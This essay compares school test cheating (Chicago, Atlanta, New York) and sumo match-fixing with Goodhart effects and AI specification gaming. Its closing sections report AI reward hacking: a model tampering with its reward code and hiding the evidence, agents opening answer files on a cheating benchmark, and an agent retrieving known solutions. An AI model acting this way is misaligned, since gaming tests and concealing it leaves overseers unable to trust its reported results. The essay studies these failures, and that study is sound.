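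### Where cheating was easy or useful

Some other patterns in Jacob and Levitt also fit the idea that teachers weighed the drawbacks of cheating against its benefits. Cheating was 65 percent less likely in classes that mixed two grades, where pupils take two different versions of the test and a teacher needs two sets of answers to cheat. Cheating was about 20 percent more common when the share of pupils whose scores counted in official reports was 10 percentage points higher, though this estimate falls by nearly half once the regression includes more details about the class and school.

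Teachers who gave the exam to their own pupils were about 50 percent more likely to cheat. Only third-grade teachers tested their own pupils, so the difference may partly reflect something else about third grade, which makes it weaker evidence that opportunity matters.

The choice of pupils is more telling, because it's hard to think of an innocent reason for it. Teachers in cheating classrooms were less likely to alter the answer sheets of children whose scores didn't count. They cheated most for children between the 25th and 50th percentiles nationally, just below the norm that decided probation.

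Cheating was also more common in schools with younger teachers. The Reporter's article suggests this may be because principals could dismiss most new teachers at will. But these schools differed from others in many ways, so the regressions can't show that job insecurity was the cause.

### Atlanta and New York

Atlanta is the best-known later case, and on its face it supports the view that pressure from above leads to cheating. According to Fox 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta Public Schools cheating scandal*, a state report in 2011 found cheating in at least 44 schools and implicated 178 educators, 38 of them principals. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution reports that 35 people were indicted, 21 pleaded guilty, and 11 of the 12 who stood trial were convicted. About 150 educators resigned, retired or lost their appeals to keep their jobs. Prosecutors said that the superintendent, Beverly Hall, had put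 enormous pressure on staff to raise scores (Education Week, 2018).

Cheating in Atlanta was much more organised than in Chicago, where Jacob and Levitt thought individual teachers did most of it and found signs of central direction in only about two schools. The Atlanta case doesn't settle whether higher stakes caused the cheating, though, because a criminal trial doesn't compare the schools involved with similar schools under less pressure.

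New York does offer such comparisons, and they suggest the opposite. Dee, Dobbie, Jacob and Rockoff (2019), in *The Causes and Consequences of Test Score Manipulation*, studied the Regents exams, which pupils had to pass to graduate from high school. Until reforms began in 2011, teachers marked their own school's exams, and the state required maths and science exams that scored from 60 to 64, just below the pass mark of 65, to be marked again. Andrews (2016) reports that pupils were 14 times as likely to get 65 as 64 in history, and five times as likely in English.

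Dee and colleagues estimated how the scores would have been distributed without these spikes. From 2004 to 2010, teachers had inflated about 44 percent of the scores that would otherwise have fallen just short of a cutoff, or about 6 percent of all the exams. They then looked for signs that pressure on schools was responsible:

| Comparison | Share of near misses inflated |
|---|---|
| Before federal and city school ratings | 60.0% |
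| After both | 42.4% |
| Schools that missed federal targets | 44.1% |
| Schools that met them | 43.8% |
| Schools in a trial of bonuses for results | 41.3% |
| Control schools in the trial | 44.2% |

The last pair is particularly good evidence because the trial assigned schools at random and offered up to $3,000 for each union-represented staff member. Schools that missed federal targets had only 0.3 points more inflation than those that met them. In the table's other two comparisons, inflation was lower where the school or its teachers had more to gain.

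Dee and colleagues concluded that an important motive was "altruism", meaning that teachers wanted to spare pupils the consequences of narrowly failing. They based this largely on ruling out other explanations, since they had no data on who marked which exam. But it fits the finding that inflation at another cutoff, 55, faded as that score stopped mattering for graduation. The stakes that mattered were therefore the pupils'. An inflated score made a pupil about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to complete the requirements for a more advanced diploma, perhaps because some pupils moved on without having learned the basics.

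A study of Swedish schools, described by Sievertsen (2022) in *Assessments in Education*, also suggests that teachers don't need a direct incentive to manipulate scores. The Swedish teachers had none, but they raised scores anyway, mainly for pupils who had done worse than their earlier work predicted.

New York's results don't necessarily apply to Chicago. Giving an essay one more mark is easier to excuse than rubbing out a child's answer, so a teacher may do the first out of sympathy but need a stronger reason for the second. Chicago's teachers may also have felt sympathy, which Levitt listed among the reasons they might cheat for children at risk of repeating a grade. But sympathy doesn't easily explain the contrast between reading and maths, because pupils needed to pass both.

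Later suspicions in Chicago involved methods that answer sheets would not reveal. Chalkbeat's *A test with no time limit* (2020) reported on an inspector general's finding that some schools had spread a test over several days, with frequent pauses, when the average pupil nationally takes about an hour to finish it. The district replied that the report contained little evidence of cheating.

New York State reduced the opportunity to inflate scores without lowering the stakes. In 2011 it barred schools from re-marking near misses, and the inflated share fell from more than 60 percent in June 2010 to between 13 and 17 percent a year later. In June 2012 some schools sent their exams to central sites for marking. The inflated share fell to 0.4 percent at those schools and stayed at about 12 percent at the others. By 2013 all New York City high schools used central marking and the inflation was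 gone, although pupils still needed a 65 to graduate.

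## How well does the case fit Goodhart's law and specification gaming?

The first chapter of *Freakonomics*, by Levitt and the journalist Stephen Dubner, compares the Chicago teachers with Japan's elite sumo wrestlers. The comparison is useful because sumo has a bright-line rule much like Chicago's, and because police later found direct evidence that wrestlers were cheating.

### Teachers and sumo wrestlers

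Sumo wrestlers in the top ranks fight 15 bouts per tournament. A wrestler who wins eight is sure to rise in the rankings, and one who wins only seven falls. *Winning Isn't Everything*, a 2002 paper by Duggan and Levitt, found that the eighth win was worth about 11 places, compared with about three for any other win, and that each place was worth roughly $3,000 a year. A wrestler who starts the last day with seven wins and seven losses therefore has far more to gain than an opponent with eight wins has to lose. Both can benefit if the opponent loses on purpose and gets something in return.

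In more than 32,000 bouts between 1989 and 2000, 26 percent of wrestlers finished a tournament with exactly eight wins and only 12 percent with seven. If every bout were a coin toss, each result would occur just under 20 percent of the time. According to *Freakonomics*, wrestlers on 7–7 beat opponents on 8–6 about 80 percent of the time, when they would be expected to win slightly less than half. In Duggan and Levitt's regressions, which cover all opponents whose own eighth win was not at stake, the excess win rate is about 25 percentage points on the last day, 15 the day before and roughly zero on day 11. If honest bouts split evenly and the wrestler who needs the win always gets it in a fixed bout, an excess of 25 points means half of these last-day bouts were fixed.

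Wrestlers might just try harder when they need to win, so Duggan and Levitt looked at the next time the same two men met. The wrestler who had needed the win won about 7 percentage points less often than expected, and by the meeting after that his results were back to normal. The dip appeared only when he had won the earlier bout, which a returned favour would explain and extra effort wouldn't. The excess wins also disappeared in tournaments held while the press was reporting on match-fixing.

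In 2011, police investigating illegal betting on baseball found text messages about fixed bouts. The Irish Times' *Match-rigging blow fells sumo's showcase* reported that 13 wrestlers had told each other how and when to fake fights, for thousands of euros at a time. The sumo association called off its March tournament, the first cancellation since 1946, according to The Columbian's *Sumo tournament canceled amid match-fixing scandal* (2011). It eventually concluded that 23 people were involved. In *Match-Rigging in Professional Sumo*, Hori and Iwamoto repeated Duggan and Levitt's analysis with later bouts. The excess had already fallen by more than half after 2000, and they could no longer detect it after the scandal. The wrestlers the association punished had, on average, been the most involved, though this doesn't clear the others.

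The methods for detecting cheating by teachers and wrestlers both compare results with what honest people would probably have produced, then look for a later reversal that good teaching or extra effort wouldn't explain. The pupils' scores fell because they had never learned the material, while the wrestlers apparently lost in return for an earlier win. Chicago's answer sheets also provided a second kind of evidence, which win-loss records do not.

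Hori and Iwamoto found no sign of match-fixing among trainee wrestlers, even though they also have a threshold, at the fourth win. The association usually pairs trainees with the same record, so both need the win equally. Trainees also have little money and are unlikely to meet again in the next tournament. This suggests that a steep reward may not produce cheating if there is no easy way to cheat, which fits the low rate of cheating in Chicago's mixed-grade classes.

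### Is corruption inevitable?

Critics of school testing have used Campbell's law to argue that high stakes do far more damage than a few cheating teachers could. *The Inevitable Corruption of Indicators and Educators Through High-Stakes Testing* (Nichols and Berliner, 2005) sorts hundreds of news stories, along with research studies and educators' accounts, into ten categories, the first of which is cheating by administrators and teachers. In Texas, for example, an administrator gave weak pupils incorrect ID numbers so that their scores would not count towards the district's average. Other categories include pushing weak pupils out of school, narrowing the curriculum and misreporting dropouts. Nichols and Berliner concluded that high-stakes tests "cannot be trusted" and that schools need a different system of indicators.

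Their collection is good evidence that corruption takes many forms, but weak evidence of how common it is, because newspapers rarely report on tests that go without incident. "Inevitable" is also ambiguous. Some cheating may well be inevitable in a country with tens of thousands of schools, but that doesn't mean most scores are false.

Richard Phelps, a defender of standardised testing, objects in Nonpartisan Education's *Campbell's Law is like Campbell's Soup* that the law applies to almost any measurement people know about, including the alternatives to standardised tests. Teachers grade partly on effort, participation and behaviour, all of which pupils can fake, and many teachers report pressure to give high grades and promote pupils who don't deserve it. Even a test with no official stakes can mislead if an administrator reuses the same questions every year and boasts about the rising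 scores. Phelps thinks abolishing external tests would only hide the corruption.

Phelps is right that the critics need to compare tests with the alternatives. New York's inflated exam scores support him, since teachers there seem to have acted mostly out of sympathy for pupils, not because of pressure on their schools. But he leaves out an important part of Campbell's law, that corruption grows as an indicator is used more for decisions. Corruption can exist everywhere and still be more common where an indicator is used more. In Chicago, the contrast between reading and maths suggests that higher stakes caused some of the cheating, though probably not most of it.

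Jacob and Levitt were much less pessimistic than Nichols and Berliner. They thought outright cheating was too rare to be a serious argument against high-stakes testing, and that schools could prevent most of it cheaply with better security. Score inflation in New York ended after marking was centralized, which supports their second point. But better security doesn't stop a school from neglecting science or concentrating on children just below the norm, and much of the damage Nichols and Berliner describe is of this kind.

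### Did the measure collapse?

If Goodhart's law means that a measure becomes useless once it is a target, the Chicago study is a poor example. The randomly chosen classes kept most of their gains on the 2002 retest, six years after the ITBS became a target. A rough calculation also suggests that cheating hardly affected the citywide average. Suppose 2 percent of classes cheat on a test, and each gains 16 standard score units its pupils didn't earn, which is about what the likely cheaters lost in reading on the retest. The average then rises by 0.02 × 16, or about 0.3 units, compared with a typical year's gain of 15.

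The effect is much larger among classes with unusual results. Using their strictest cutoffs, Jacob and Levitt estimate that about 11 in 1,000 classes cheated on any one test. All of these were among the 50 in 1,000 whose scores rose and fell back most sharply, so cheating accounts for at least a fifth of that group. A district could still learn something from the ITBS about how its pupils were doing in general, but if it used very large gains to identify its best teachers, it could easily have rewarded teachers who cheated.

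The retest is also weaker evidence about Goodhart's law than about cheating, because it used another version of the ITBS. Pupils whose teachers had drilled them in the skills that the ITBS emphasises would have done well on both versions, and their scores could still have exaggerated what they had learned more broadly. Jacob's earlier paper gives some reason to suspect this, since he found that the reform did not raise younger pupils' scores on a low-stakes state exam. If the ITBS became a worse measure for the whole city, ordinary teaching to the test is a more plausible cause than falsified answers.

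Campbell's law fits the evidence better because it allows for degrees of corruption. Goodhart's original remark, that a regularity will "tend to collapse" under pressure, falls in between. The Chicago evidence supports the claim that pressure weakens the link between scores and learning, but not that it destroys it.

### Which kind of Goodhart effect?

Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as a collapse in the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy, caused by optimising the proxy. They describe four types, and parts of the Chicago case fit more than one.

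*Regressional* effects come from noise. A score is partly learning and partly luck, so choosing the classes with the highest scores also selects lucky ones. If learning and luck are independent and vary by the same amount, luck typically accounts for about 10 points of a score that is 20 points above average. This happens even when everyone is honest, which is why the retest needed comparison classes.

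*Extremal* effects occur when the proxy reaches values where its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. In Chicago, ordinary score gains were probably honest, but enormous gains combined with strange answer patterns often came from cheating. A district that had studied only ordinary classes would have trusted the enormous gains too much.

*Causal* effects occur when the "regulator", whoever is using the measure to pursue the goal, does something that breaks the link between the measure and the goal. One of Manheim and Garrabrant's examples is a teacher who changes test scores, which adds nothing to learning and makes the scores less useful. This resembles the Chicago case, but they explain in a footnote that the example treats the teacher as the regulator. In Chicago the regulator was the district, and the teachers were agents with goals of their own.

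The teachers' cheating therefore belongs mainly under the *adversarial* type. The closest match is what Manheim and Garrabrant call a cobra effect, after a story, possibly untrue, that the authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people bred more of them to collect the money. The regulator rewards the agent for raising the metric, and the agent finds a way to raise it that the regulator had ignored or assumed would stay constant. A simplified version for Chicago is

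$$\text{score} = \text{learning} + Y, \qquad \text{teacher's goal} = \text{old goal} + \text{reward for score}$$

where *Y* is whatever staff add to the score by falsifying answers. The district could treat *Y* as zero if nobody had a reason to change it. The reward gave staff a reason.

But a cobra effect requires the regulator's incentive to cause the behaviour, and most of the cheating that Jacob and Levitt detected after 1996 would probably have happened without the new rules. Manheim and Garrabrant describe another adversarial category, "misalignment", in which agents corrupt a measure for their own purposes because they know the regulator will act on it. New York's teachers fit this well if they were trying to help pupils graduate. Some of Chicago's may fit it too, although nobody knows why they cheated before 1996. People usually describe the whole Chicago case as a cobra effect, but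 that is too simple.

### Loopholes and broken rules

Another question, in AI researchers' terms, is whether the teachers exploited a badly designed reward or interfered with how the district recorded it. Altering an answer sheet is close to reward tampering. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering with the reward function, the rule that turns information into a reward, from tampering with the information that goes into it. The Chicago staff who cheated tampered with the information. The answer key and the scoring machine worked correctly, but the sheets no longer recorded what the pupils had answered.

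The long runs of identical letters at the end of some classes' answer sheets, which Jacob and Levitt left out of their estimate, are closer to specification gaming. The test had no penalty for wrong answers, so filling in a blank could only raise a score. In Jacob and Levitt's suspect classroom, the five pupils who left the last eight questions blank would have gained about two right answers each, on average, by guessing. A penalty for wrong answers would have removed most of the benefit of filling in blanks, but would have done little to stop anyone changing wrong answers to right ones.

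Even here, it matters who marked the answers. A teacher who tells children to guess is using a loophole in the scoring. Filling in the blanks after the children have left uses the same loophole, but it also records answers that no child gave.

| Practice | Did Chicago's rules forbid it? | Did the pupils give the answers? | Closest AI term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drilling skills that the test emphasises | No | Yes | Specification gaming, if wider learning suffers |
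| Telling pupils to guess when time runs out | Apparently not | Yes | Specification gaming |
| Teaching questions from a kept copy | Yes | Yes | Contamination (test questions in the training data) |
| Altering answer sheets | Yes | No | Reward tampering |

These categories overlap, and researchers don't all draw the same lines between them. Krakovna and colleagues count copying homework as specification gaming, so an act can break a rule and still fit the term. The last row of the table differs from the others because the record itself is false.

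### How writers on AI use such cases

Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, use teacher cheating to support the claim that people almost inevitably game metrics that have too much power. They mention teachers and principals who altered scores in six states, though not Illinois, and English hospitals that manipulated waiting times. They also point out that when a cheating teacher's pupils move on, their scores drop back to normal, and the next teacher may be penalised or even fired for it. Jacob and Levitt's method relies on this drop, so a district that judged teachers by yearly gains would have blamed the honest teachers who taught those pupils next.

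*Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) cites *Rotten Apples* as an example of "teaching-to-the-test". This is a mistake, because *Rotten Apples* studies falsified results and treats heavy teaching of a few topics as an innocent explanation to rule out. The mistake is understandable, since Jacob and Levitt open with the same theory of incentives that Haupt and colleagues use.

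The difference matters for what one would do about it. Haupt and colleagues model an AI benchmark as a contract between its designer and a laboratory that wants a high score. With one test item and one kind of effort, the best weight for the item is

$$v = \frac{xw}{x + rs}$$

where *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how easily effort improves performance on it, *s* is the noise in the result and *r* is the laboratory's dislike of risk. This is a sensible response to teaching to the test, because a designer can give more weight to the skills that people value. But the model assumes that a higher score on a valuable item is a real improvement. Someone who can change the answers can raise any item, whatever its weight, so the remedy for Chicago's problem is to secure the answer sheets.

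Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) also opens with teaching to the test, then describes reward tampering as a more troubling form of specification gaming. Its researchers trained a language model on a series of tasks that rewarded increasingly serious dishonesty, from flattering a user's political views to altering a checklist so unfinished work looked finished. They then gave it access to a copy of the code that computed its reward. The model tampered with the reward in 45 of 32,768 trials and hid the evidence in seven of those, although nobody had trained it to do either. A model without the dishonest training never tampered with its reward in 100,000 trials.

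The altered checklist is a fairly close parallel to an altered answer sheet. But the experiment concerns whether small acts of dishonesty lead to worse ones, and the Chicago study provides no evidence on that. Jacob and Levitt's data don't identify teachers, so the data can't show whether teachers who filled in blanks one year were changing answers the next. Anthropic also cautions that the set-up was artificial, since the researchers rewarded dishonesty and told the model it was in training.

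### AI agents that cheat on tests

By 2026, researchers could find cheating without such an artificial set-up. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents difficult tasks along with opportunities to cheat. In one task, an agent must work out where a photograph was taken, but the image's metadata points to a file containing the coordinates. The agent may notice the pointer, but reading the file counts as cheating. Across ten kinds of task, overall scores ranged from 11.2 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 to 77.9 percent for xAI's Grok 4.7. Reminders to do honest work often reduced cheating but did not reliably prevent it.

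Comparing these figures with Chicago's doesn't show that AI agents are many times less honest than teachers. Phan and colleagues planted the opportunities to cheat and counted unsuccessful attempts, while Jacob and Levitt could detect only cheating large enough to leave a pattern in the answers. The acts also differ, since opening a file of answers is more like using a stolen copy of the test than like altering the results.

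*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an audit that is closer to Jacob and Levitt's approach, because it searched the records of an existing test. The coding company Cursor had an AI model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at a programming benchmark. The reviewing model classified 63 percent of the successful attempts as cases where the agent had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out.

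Teachers know the rules, which is a common objection to comparing them with AI systems. The objection is strong for early examples of specification gaming, such as a program that steered a boat in circles to collect points instead of finishing a race. It is weaker for recent agents. In one of Phan and colleagues' tasks, Claude Opus 5 failed seven times to design an acceptable protein, wrote that it should not look at a colleague's designs, and opened the file containing them in its next step.

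Motive is a bigger difference. Chicago's teachers could lose their jobs, and some may have felt sorry for their pupils. An AI agent has no salary or career at stake in a test, and it's unclear how much the risk of getting caught affects it. Sumo wrestlers' excess wins disappeared when journalists were watching, and cheating in Chicago seems to have declined after the 2002 investigation. Phan and colleagues, by contrast, found no less cheating in attempts where agents expressed suspicion that someone was testing their honesty.

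Cheating also spreads differently in AI training. As Rogero explains, training strengthens whatever earns a high score, so cheating that succeeds during training becomes more likely in later versions of the model. A teacher who gets away with cheating may do it again, but this doesn't change how teachers in other schools behave. Chicago would be a closer parallel if the district had trained all its new teachers to imitate those whose classes scored highest, without checking how the classes got those scores.

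A measure can fail more badly when cheating accounts for more of the results. Chicago's average stayed close to the truth because only a small minority of classrooms cheated. A benchmark score usually describes a single model, so if that model cheats in most of its successful attempts, too few of its successes are honest to keep the score accurate.
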